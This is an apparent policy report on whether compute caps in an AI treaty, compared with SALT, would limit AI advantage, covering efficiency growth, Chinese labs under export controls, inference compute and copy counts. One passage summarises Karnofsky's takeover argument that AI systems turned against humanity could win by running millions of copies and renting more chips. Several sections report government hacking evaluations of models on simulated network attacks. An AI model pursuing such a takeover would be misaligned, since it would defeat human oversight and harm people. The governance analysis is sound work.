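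Results for individual levels ranged from about 2 to 30,000 times a year, partly because the first model to reach a level may be unusually inefficient. At one level, the first model was xAI's Grok 3. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with much less compute, a difference too large to be explained by a week of algorithmic progress. Leaving out Grok 3 and the largest Llama model lowers the average to 44 and keeps the median at 16. MIRI's overall estimate, which also takes other studies into account, is 20 times a year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 200.

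As a simpler check, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* compares two models from the Chinese Qwen family, released seven and a half months apart. The newer one performed better with about a tenth of the training compute, which corresponds to an increase in training efficiency of about 40-fold per year. It also reasoned at length before answering, so it used more compute to run, which offset some of the saving in training.

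Followers have an advantage because they can train on the leader's outputs, may learn the leader's methods, and know that the result is possible. The frontier's rate of progress is also harder to define, because it depends on what older methods would have achieved with far more compute. Nobody trained such models, so researchers have to extrapolate from smaller ones.

Efficiency gains are not necessarily slower at the frontier. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found a 44-fold gain in image recognition over seven years but suggested that efficiency may grow faster before an ability first appears. Achieving the same result with the methods of a few decades earlier might have required an astronomical amount of compute.

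However, evidence from released models suggests that performance at the frontier has depended mostly on compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning. Training compute accounted for 80 to 90 percent of the performance of the best models. The best late model used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as the best early one, while algorithmic progress shared across the industry contributed a factor of only 7.5. Efficiency mattered much more below the frontier, where the compute that major developers needed for a score of 15 percent fell 50-fold.

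These results may understate what post-training can do, because the best late model in the study was GPT-4.5, a very large model without reasoning training. On Ho and colleagues' broader scale, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, while o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released earlier, scores 2.28.

The largest training runs have probably exceeded 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Developers under a cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would therefore spend the first years catching up with existing models before reaching new abilities.

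### A cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP after four years

Suppose two states adopt this cap, the one in MIRI's draft agreement, and efficiency grows by a factor of *g* each year. After *t* years, the largest legal run has an effective compute of 10<sup>24</sup> × g<sup>t</sup>. To keep effective compute constant, the parties would have to divide the cap by *g* every year.

| Efficiency gain per year | Effective compute of a run at the cap after four years | Cap needed by then to keep effective compute at 10<sup>24</sup> | Years until efficiency has grown 100-fold |
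|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 6.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 6.6 |
| 3 times | 8.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 4.2 |
| 6 times | 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 7.7 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 2.6 |
| 10 times | 10<sup>28</sup> | 10<sup>20</sup> | 2.0 |

The parties would have to cut the cap by two-thirds in the first year at threefold growth, and by five-sixths at sixfold growth. An agreement that took two and a half years to revise, about as long as the first SALT talks lasted, would fall behind by a factor of 16 in the first case and almost 90 in the second.

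Once efficiency has grown 100-fold, a run at the cap matches a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP at the start of the treaty. A run of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, the level below which MIRI's draft requires neither approval nor monitoring, then matches a run at the cap at the start of the treaty. At the rates for catching up with known abilities, a 100-fold gain would take 20 months if efficiency grows 16-fold a year and a little over 13 months if it grows 60-fold a year.

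Lowering the cap would also not affect unmonitored computers. A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest left unmonitored under MIRI's draft, would at first need four years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. After two years of threefold annual growth, it could get the same result in a little over five months, or in about six weeks if the growth were sixfold. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that compute-based governance would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

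Monitoring the original number more accurately would not solve this. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that even if inspectors can prove that a developer stayed under a given number of operations, someone still has to establish that the limit serves its purpose.

All these calculations assume that efficiency would keep growing at its past rate under a cap. But the estimates of that rate come from a period when the compute used for the largest runs was also growing four- or fivefold a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies growth in efficiency, growth in compute and improvements in hardware to get a tenfold annual increase in effective compute. This is a reasonable way to describe the past, but if efficiency grew partly because compute did, a cap would slow both.

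### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach and colleagues provide the main evidence that efficiency depended on compute. They trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage widened as the models improved. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one.

They then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, their figure for typical notable models in 2023. At that scale, the move to the transformer gave a 352-fold gain, the better balance between network and data 3.7-fold, and all the other changes together 2.6-fold, for a total of about 3,360-fold. The first two gains depend on scale and make up 88 percent of the total in logarithmic terms. With very small training runs, the total gain over the same period was under 100-fold.

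Efficiency can therefore appear to grow without any new algorithms. If developers train the same modern transformer with more compute each year, its efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63 percent a year, while its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two. The usual way of measuring progress would attribute the 63 percent growth to better algorithms, although only the amount of compute changed.

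*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives two simple equations for how capability could rise under a compute cap. In the usual model, capability is A × T, where *A* is the quality of algorithms and *T* is training compute. With *T* fixed, doubling *A* still doubles capability. In an extreme alternative, capability is min(A, T) × T, so better algorithms raise capability only until *A* reaches *T*.

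The evidence for strong scale dependence is limited. An earlier paper, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, looked for the effect in data on published models and found it negligible. Gundlach and colleagues tested it directly, but their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters (weights), and Epoch AI notes that they extrapolated their results across about five orders of magnitude. Their experiments also left out post-training and any methods introduced after 2023.

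A cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would preserve what the transformer has already contributed, since it is far above the scale at which Gundlach and colleagues calculated a 352-fold gain. Developers would lose only the further gains from training the same designs on more compute. If they found only small improvements that work at any scale, at the pace implied by a factor of 2.6 over six years, efficiency would grow by about 17 percent a year, and effective compute after four years would be only 1.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. This is a pessimistic case, because it excludes better data, post-training and any new design as important as the transformer.

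*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* raises the possibility that developers have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. If so, a lasting cap could also redirect research towards methods that improve small runs.

### Compute for experiments

Researchers also need compute to find out which ideas work. A developer may try many variations in small trials before the final training run, but Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has described many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Researchers under a cap might also discard a method that does poorly in small trials but would have been valuable in a larger model. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* describes a review of past advances, which found that the largest ones needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

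Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turned this idea into a forecast. They used the time horizon, a measure from the American nonprofit METR. It is the length of software task, in the time a person would need, that a model can complete half the time. In their model, algorithmic quality *A* improves with the compute *E* that researchers spend on experiments:

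dA/dt ∝ A<sup>1−β</sup> × E<sup>λ</sup>

The exponent β determines how quickly good ideas become harder to find, and λ determines how much extra experiments help. If *E* grows at a steady rate, *A* eventually grows at a steady rate proportional to *E*'s. Time horizons then grow in proportion to total research compute, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizons.

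The researchers applied this to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute grows quickly until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Models would first complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, four years later than if compute kept growing at the old rate. The delay would be seven years for 80 percent reliability.

This is a forecast of slower growth, whereas a treaty might stop growth altogether. Suppose β is 1 and efficiency is tripling each year when a treaty freezes all research compute. By the equation, efficiency then rises by the same amount every year instead of tripling. After four years it has grown by a factor of 5.4 instead of 81, and a run at the cap has an effective compute of 5.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> instead of 8.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

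A cap on the size of each training run would slow progress much less if the number of chips could still grow, because developers could run more experiments below the cap every year. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, algorithms would then improve as fast as before. The researchers estimate that algorithmic efficiency has grown about 3.5-fold a year. If training compute grew fourfold a year over the same period, stopping only the growth in training compute would cut the growth rate of time horizons by only a little over half.

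The forecast depends heavily on the assumption that compute, rather than the supply of researchers, limits research. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rules out a software-only takeoff, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without more chips. Epoch AI thinks the need for compute makes such a takeoff less likely but still possible. It also observes that capabilities had recently improved for a year with little growth in training compute, and attributes this mainly to better data.

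Nobody has yet seen a leading developer work for years with a fixed stock of chips. Chinese laboratories come closest, because American export controls restrict their access to the most advanced chips.

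## Chinese laboratories under chip export controls as a test

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department stopped companies from selling the most powerful AI chips to China without a licence. China never agreed to this limit, and the United States accepted no limit itself, but what has happened since gives some idea of how a quantitative limit affects quality.

### What the controls limited

The 2022 rule restricted chips by performance, not number, and covered those that exceeded set limits on both computing speed and the rate of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, soon offered China the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. The Commerce Department banned the H800 a year later, and Nvidia designed the H20, which calculated much more slowly but was still good at running trained models. The government blocked the H20 in April 2025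 and allowed it again that summer. In December 2025, President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the much faster H200.

Chinese companies could also rent chips they could not buy, and had long leased computing capacity from data centres elsewhere in Asia. By late November 2026, the Commerce Department had tightened its rules on such leasing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The change reportedly left the region with more capacity than it could use.

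China's own factories have not filled the gap left by chip export controls. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* explains that American controls on chipmaking equipment make large-scale production more expensive, and that the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. It predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips, when they can get them, for at least the next few years.

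Chinese laboratories therefore had fewer and worse chips than their American rivals, though their stock could still grow. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the typical disadvantage at roughly tenfold. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined. Those two are among the smaller Chinese companies, so tenfold is only a rough figure for the country.

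### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

The best-known Chinese response was V3, a model that the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released in December 2024. According to DeepSeek's technical report, the company trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a chip that Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. Training took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or a little under two months on that hardware.

V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, a word or piece of a word. Training takes about six operations per active weight per token, and DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens, so the total was about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Using every weight for each token would have taken about 18 times as many operations. DeepSeek also did many of the calculations with less precise numbers, which is faster, and wrote software that kept the chips calculating while data crossed the slow connections.

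The reported chip-hours are plausible. At the H100's rated speed, which the H800 roughly shares, they allow at most about 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and DeepSeek needed only a third of that.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it made by training V3 to reason at length. The model attempted each problem several times, and the training reinforced the attempts that scored above their average. This avoided the second network that other methods needed to judge the attempts. R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 on some tests. According to a speculative estimate from Epoch AI, R1 used about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in total, perhaps a tenth of what OpenAI used for o1.

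DeepSeek's V3 report put the cost of one training run at less than $6 million by multiplying the chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 each. Many news reports said that DeepSeek had matched OpenAI for that amount. The V3 report explicitly excluded earlier research and trial runs, and the figure also omits salaries and the purchase of the chips. These omissions are large. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research spending before listing their shares, and Epoch AI found that final training runs accounted for a minority of what each spent on compute for research and development. Comparing $6 million with an American laboratory's whole research budget therefore greatly overstates DeepSeek's efficiency.

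### Better models from almost the same training compute

DeepSeek's later models are more informative about quantitative limits because their training compute hardly grew. Epoch AI publishes estimates of training compute alongside scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number.

| Model | Country | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
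| GPT-4 | United States | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 126.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 133.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | United States | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 142.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | China | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 142.2 |
| Grok 4 | United States | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> (speculative) | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | United States | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> (speculative) | 150.0 |
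| DeepSeek-V3.2 | China | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | China | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 148.2 |

DeepSeek's V3.2 scored 13 points higher than V3 had a year earlier, with only 27 percent more training compute. That gain is more than half the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Kimi K2.5, from the Beijing company Moonshot, came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release, with about an eleventh of the compute. A treaty that banned training runs above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would have allowed all four Chinese models and none of the American ones.

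The comparison makes the Chinese models look somewhat better than they are. V3.2 used long reasoning and V3 did not, so part of the gain came from using more compute for each answer. The training figures also exclude the compute used for experiments and for any stronger models whose outputs the developers may have used.

### How far behind Chinese models are

The most capable Chinese models are mostly open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, while the leading American models are closed. The gap between open and closed models is therefore a fair guide to the gap between the two countries. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January.

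Epoch AI reached that estimate with a lenient test, which counted an open model as having caught up unless the older closed model was significantly better. When it required the open model to score higher, the lag rose to six months. The average gap in ability was 8 ECI points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14, and that every model at the frontier was American.

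Developers can tune their models to public benchmarks, so private tests are a useful check. In May 2026 CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, compared with the roughly two months implied by DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks. In July CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that model similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. These are some of the scores, in percent.

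| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100 | 99.5 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive) | 39.3 | 32 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Rewriting a program in another language (PortBench, not public) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

All four models score close to the maximum on the mathematics and science tests, but the two American models score nearly twice as high as the other two on the private programming test. *How far behind are open models?* compares separate sets of public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Interconnects, an AI newsletter, argues that CAISI's and Epoch AI's results are also incomplete because both test models with simple software instead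 of the coding tools the models were trained to use.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied only hacking ability. In July 2026 its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the frontier by four to seven months, compared with six to ten for the open models of 2025. GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older on 70 short tasks, but on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI warned that its results could not be applied to other abilities, and that open models might not repeat the large jump that American models had made in April.

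Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, did better than GLM-5.2 but fell well short of that jump. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in the Chrome browser's code, Kimi K3 never became able to run programs of its choice. The best American models did so in about half of their attempts.

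By October the lag in hacking ability had grown slightly, to six or seven months for GLM-5.3, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Tom's Hardware suggested in November that the overall gap might reach nine months. It reported that the leading American model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, another combination of benchmarks, while the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. In June the leading models had scored 60 and 51, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), but the index's method changed between June and November.

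Bloomberg Intelligence reached the opposite conclusion in October. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that Bloomberg put the gap at a record low of 3 percent and questioned whether the export controls were useful. Its evidence was a single benchmark, LiveBench, where DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. Small differences near the top of one benchmark are poor evidence of how long a follower needs to catch up, and the private tests are better.

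### Why the gap stayed small

Chinese developers think quality depends a good deal on the quantity of compute, even if a tenfold disadvantage costs a laboratory only four to nine months. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. DeepSeek's report on V3.2 attributed the model's narrower general knowledge to less training compute. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, complained that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power and left little for research. Zhipu's Tang Jie, quoted by Epoch AI, thought the gap with the United States might be widening.

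Followers can also copy methods. Several laboratories produced reasoning models within months of o1, some with several times less training compute. Epoch AI gives an earlier example from biology, where a small academic team came close to reproducing Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 within seven months, although little information was public. But Epoch AI doubts copying makes up for a tenfold disadvantage. American laboratories can copy Chinese methods just as easily, and a follower who learns of a new method still needs perhaps three months to train a model with it.

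Distillation helps the follower much more than the leader. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, but several leading Chinese laboratories deny relying on distillation. Distillation requires relatively little data. Developers have distilled R1 into smaller models with about 4 billion tokens, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the compute needed for broad abilities several-fold, which would narrow a tenfold gap without closing it.

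Narrow skills seem to transfer more easily than broad ones. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a model with 1.5 billion weights, the small model scored 84 percent on a mathematics test where R1 scored 97. On a graduate-level science test, it scored 34 percent to R1's 72. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weak results in hacking. Tuning to public benchmarks would produce a similar pattern, and in *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) suspects Moonshot of doing this. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, a competitor of Moonshot.

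The controls also failed to keep out all the restricted chips. Chinese laboratories had H800s from the year when they were legal, rented chips abroad, and obtained others through smugglers. These chips probably helped them run experiments and serve customers. They cannot explain why V3.2 scored so well for its training compute, because that compute is estimated from the size of the model and its training data, regardless of how DeepSeek obtained its chips. When the United States restricted rentals in 2026, Zhipu reportedly delayed its releases for lack of chips, as one would expect if quantity still mattered. But American companies were improving their defences against distillation at about the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate.

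### A limit on both sides

These explanations have different implications for a treaty that binds every party. If Chinese laboratories had kept up through their own ingenuity alone, a limit on everyone would do little to slow AI. Copying and distillation, however, depend on someone else having built a better model first. Under a shared limit, no laboratory could use far more compute than the others to find out what works, and there would be no new models trained beyond the limit to imitate. Progress would probably slow more than it did in China, at least once developers had exhausted existing methods and models. Leakage is another reason to expect a larger slowdown, since inspections under a treaty could find chips that export controls miss.

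The same reasoning would apply if only the United States slowed down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody she asked in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough. Chinese laboratories could close the existing gap with methods and models that are already available, but pulling ahead would be harder because they would have to make the next discoveries themselves with fewer chips.

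This record only partly supports the second premise of the argument from SALT, that advantage lies mainly in model quality and much less in numbers. The gap in quality was a few months, much smaller than the two countries' chips or training runs would have led observers to expect. But the country with more chips also built every leading model, so its advantage in quality came at least partly from its advantage in quantity. The benchmarks also compare models one at a time and don't measure how many copies each side can run.

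## Copies and inference compute, the part of AI advantage that can be counted

A trained model does nothing until someone loads it onto chips and runs it. Each running copy takes up computing capacity, whether it is writing programs or breaking into networks.

The ability to run many copies of a model is the main difficulty for the premise that advantage in AI lies mainly in model quality. If much of a state's advantage comes from the number of copies it runs, a limit on chips directly restrains that part of its advantage, much as a limit on warheads would have restrained the growth that SALT's launcher limits allowed.

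### How many copies a stock of chips can run

Suppose a state has 100,000 chips that can each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, roughly the rated speed of an H100. Chips rarely reach their rated speed, so assume they run at 30 percent of it. Together they perform 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second. A model with 10<sup>11</sup> active weights needs one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token, or 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations. The chips can therefore process about 1.5 × 10<sup>8</sup> tokens a second. If each copy generates 100 tokens a second, the state can run 1.5 million copies.

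The real number would be much lower, because chips also have to move data. A model writes one token at a time, and the chips must fetch the weights from memory again for each one. Operators therefore serve many users together, so that one reading of the weights produces a token for each of them. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculated that a rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips becomes more efficient as users are added, up to about 870 at once.

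Long texts increase the work needed for each token. The chips store intermediate results for everything a copy has read and written so far, and they must read these results for every new token. Processing the text in the first place also takes more arithmetic per token as the text gets longer.

Nvidia's 3.4 million Blackwell-generation chips made up about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated how much text they could generate if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model with 32 billion active weights. It adjusted its theoretical estimate to fit 111 test runs of a nearly identical model. Each request produced 1,000 tokens. The last column of the table divides the total by 35 tokens a second, the slowest speed Epoch AI thought users would accept.

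| Tokens read per request | Tokens written per second | Copies running at once |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 14 million |

The simple method, applied to these chips, gives nearly 200 billion tokens a second, ten times the highest figure in the table and about 400 times the lowest. If the first example's estimate of 1.5 million copies fell in the same proportions, it would be about 150,000 with short texts and 4,000 with long ones.

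The figure for long texts is probably too low for agents, which are copies that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own. Epoch AI treated each request as a single exchange, but an agent that keeps its stored results between exchanges does not have to reprocess the same 128,000 tokens for every 1,000 it writes.

### The argument from numbers

In the 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky argued that AI systems that turned against humanity could win through numbers even if they were no cleverer than people. He assumed that training the first human-level system would take 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP and that running one copy would take 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s. The amount of computation used for training could then run one copy for 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running 300 million copies for a year. That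 would be over a thousand times Google's workforce and about 6 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could also earn money to rent more chips and look for ways to run more copies on each chip.

The number of copies depends on how much more computation training takes than running. Karnofsky's training run is 10,000 times as large as one of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which the largest runs have probably passed. If each copy takes as much computation to run as Karnofsky assumes, the computation used in a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP training run could run about 32,000 copies for a year. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a reply from a self-described non-specialist, accepted Karnofsky's conclusion as plausible but doubted that it needed such large numbers.

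Amodei expects much larger numbers soon. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that the resources used to train a very capable model could run millions of copies of it at 10 to 100 times human speed, which would match the size of computing clusters projected for about 2027.

Actual counts of running copies are rare. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. By the simple method, 30,000 copies writing 100 tokens a second would need only 2,000 chips, but the true number must be higher because agents work with long texts. The count leaves out Anthropic's other platforms and all the copies that serve its customers.

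### More copies, faster copies and longer reasoning

A state with spare inference compute can run more copies, run each copy faster, or let each copy reason for longer. More copies can handle more tasks at once, but they don't do each task any better.

An operator can speed up each copy by serving fewer users on the same chips, but this lowers total output. Speed helps when each step of a task depends on the one before. A copy running at ten times the speed can do the work of ten ordinary copies one job after another, and it can also finish a single chain of reasoning that ten copies could not divide among themselves. But it still has to wait for physical equipment and other software to respond, which Amodei notes may limit the benefit of the extra speed.

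Longer reasoning can improve a model's answers, so having more chips can provide something like a qualitative advantage. But it also leaves less compute for running other copies. Ord (2025) calculates in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that if a new model needs 100 times as much inference per task, its owner can apply it to only 1 percent as many tasks on the day it is ready. Alternatively, the owner could run the same number of copies at a hundredth of the speed.

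AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from Google DeepMind, shows how much inference compute can improve quality. Its network could pick a move directly or guide a search through thousands of possible continuations. Ord reports that the final network had a rating of 3,055 without search, about the level of a professional player, and 5,185 with it. The best human players were in the low 3,000s. Under the usual rating formula, a 2,130-point gap means the network without search would win about one game in 200,000 against the same network with search, although the weights are identical.

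AlphaGo Zero's developers also made these gains permanent by training the network to predict the moves that the search would choose, using the improved network to guide a new search, and repeating the process over 29 million games. Ord thinks language models might improve in the same way but says it is not at all clear that this will work. If it does, developers can also use the chips that run models to produce better models.

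For language models, Ord cites an estimate that ten times as much inference improves performance as much as a 3- to 10-fold increase in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. The gains often stop after inference has grown by a few factors of ten. In *Proving the Negative*, an article on what arms control suggests for AI, Daley (2026) still considers monitoring training compute defensible for now. But Daley does not consider training compute a permanent stand-in for capability, because inference can add abilities without a new training run.

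In *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023*, Shulman points out that a developer whose computing power grows can also train a larger model, and can gain more that way than by running more copies of the old one. A large stock of chips can therefore lead to better models as well as more copies, as the American lead over Chinese laboratories suggests.

### How success rises with the inference budget

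The simplest way to spend more inference on a task is to try it repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

A model that succeeds one time in a hundred has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Someone still has to recognize the successful attempt, which is easy when the output is a computer program that either runs or crashes and hard when it is a military plan. If the model has no chance of succeeding on any attempt, more attempts will not help.

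Reasoning models use extra computation for longer chains of thought as well as more attempts. Ord reproduces a December 2024 chart from ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests AI systems on visual puzzles, in which the scores of OpenAI's models rise as the cost per task increases about a thousandfold. The most expensive model, o3, could use 10,000 times as much computation as o1-mini, OpenAI's smallest reasoning model. The chart compares different models, so it mixes the effect of longer reasoning with that of better training.

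AISI tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on a 7-step attack on a simulated industrial control system and on the 32-step network attack that it later used for Chinese models. Each model had to work out the steps itself, with a budget of up to 100 million tokens. AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent, with no sign of a plateau. The person running the model needed no particular skill to get this gain.

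Better models improved results at least as much without extra tokens. At 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps of the attack on the company network, while Claude Opus 4.6, released 18 months later, completed 9.8. With 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. AISI reported that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, averaged 22 and finished the whole attack in three of its ten attempts. On this task, moving from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview added about six steps, as did giving Opus 4.6 ten times as many tokens.

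The newer model's lead is smaller when the two are compared at equal cost. Bowley, in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, notes that Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token as Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.6 kept gaining six steps with each tenfold increase in tokens, five times the tokens would add about four steps and leave it only two behind. But nobody tested this, and Bowley adds that the later steps take a human much longer, so Opus 4.6 might well have slowed down. The averages are also uncertain because each model had only ten runs. AISI found that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the attack in six of ten attempts in a second round of tests.

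Other tests show a similar pattern. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on two sets of software tasks by about 25 percent. AISI reports that models solved about 8 percent of its narrower hacking tasks only when the budget was at least 10 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain of that size takes about twice as many extra tokens as the last.

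Newer models also gain far more from extra tokens than older ones, according to AISI findings reported in The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. A state with a better model therefore gets more out of each additional chip, so having both a better model and more chips is worth more than the sum of the two advantages.

AISI also measured how token use grows with task length, on 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own hacking tasks. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week-long task. The 100,000 chips in the first example can process at most about 1.3 × 10<sup>13</sup> tokens a day. That would be enough for 13 million hour-long tasks at a million tokens each, but only 13,000 week-long tasks at a billion tokens each. In human working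 time, the week-long tasks add up to about 520,000 hours, compared with 13 million for the hour-long tasks. A shortage of chips would therefore restrict long projects much more than short ones.

### Lanchester's square law

Military analysts have an old formula for trading quality against numbers. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, published it during the First World War. He imagined two forces, *A* and *B*, whose members can all shoot at each other. Each member of *A* destroys enemies at a rate *a*, and each member of *B* does so at a rate *b*. The two forces then shrink as follows:

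dA/dt = −bB

dB/dt = −aA

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that aA² − bB² stays constant during the battle. The side with the larger product of quality and the square of its number wins. For example, if 1,000 soldiers fight 500 who are equally good, the larger force wins with about 866 left. For a draw, each of the 500 would have to be four times as effective. Number is squared because a larger force fires more shots and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

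If this law applied to AI, a state with ten times as many copies as its rival would be 100 times as strong, and the rival would need a model 100 times as effective to compensate. A limit on chips would then restrain most of the advantage a state could gain from AI.

The law fits AI work badly. Numbers give an advantage in Lanchester's battle because each side weakens the other's fire by killing its soldiers. Copies of a model mostly do not destroy one another, and an operator can restart one that fails. Copies working on the same research problem also tend to pursue the same promising ideas and make the same mistakes, because they share weights, and they have to wait for the same experiments. Each extra copy therefore adds less than the one before, whereas each extra soldier in Lanchester's battle adds more. The law might suit swarms of AI-controlled drones that fight each other, but a treaty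 could count those drones instead of the copies.

### Diminishing returns to copies

A better formula for research and similar work is:

Output = q × N<sup>α</sup>

Here *q* is the productivity of a single copy, *N* is the number of copies, and α is a number below one that determines how quickly returns diminish. If α is 0.5, four times as many copies produce twice the output.

Nobody has measured α well for AI systems. The closest evidence is guesses about how much faster AI would advance if researchers worked faster. Redwood Research guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that the pace of progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast. Redwood was disputing a statement from Anthropic that implied doubling would take a speedup of about 40 times. These figures correspond to exponents of 0.43 and 0.19. Since faster workers should help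 at least as much as additional ones, the exponents for copies may be lower.

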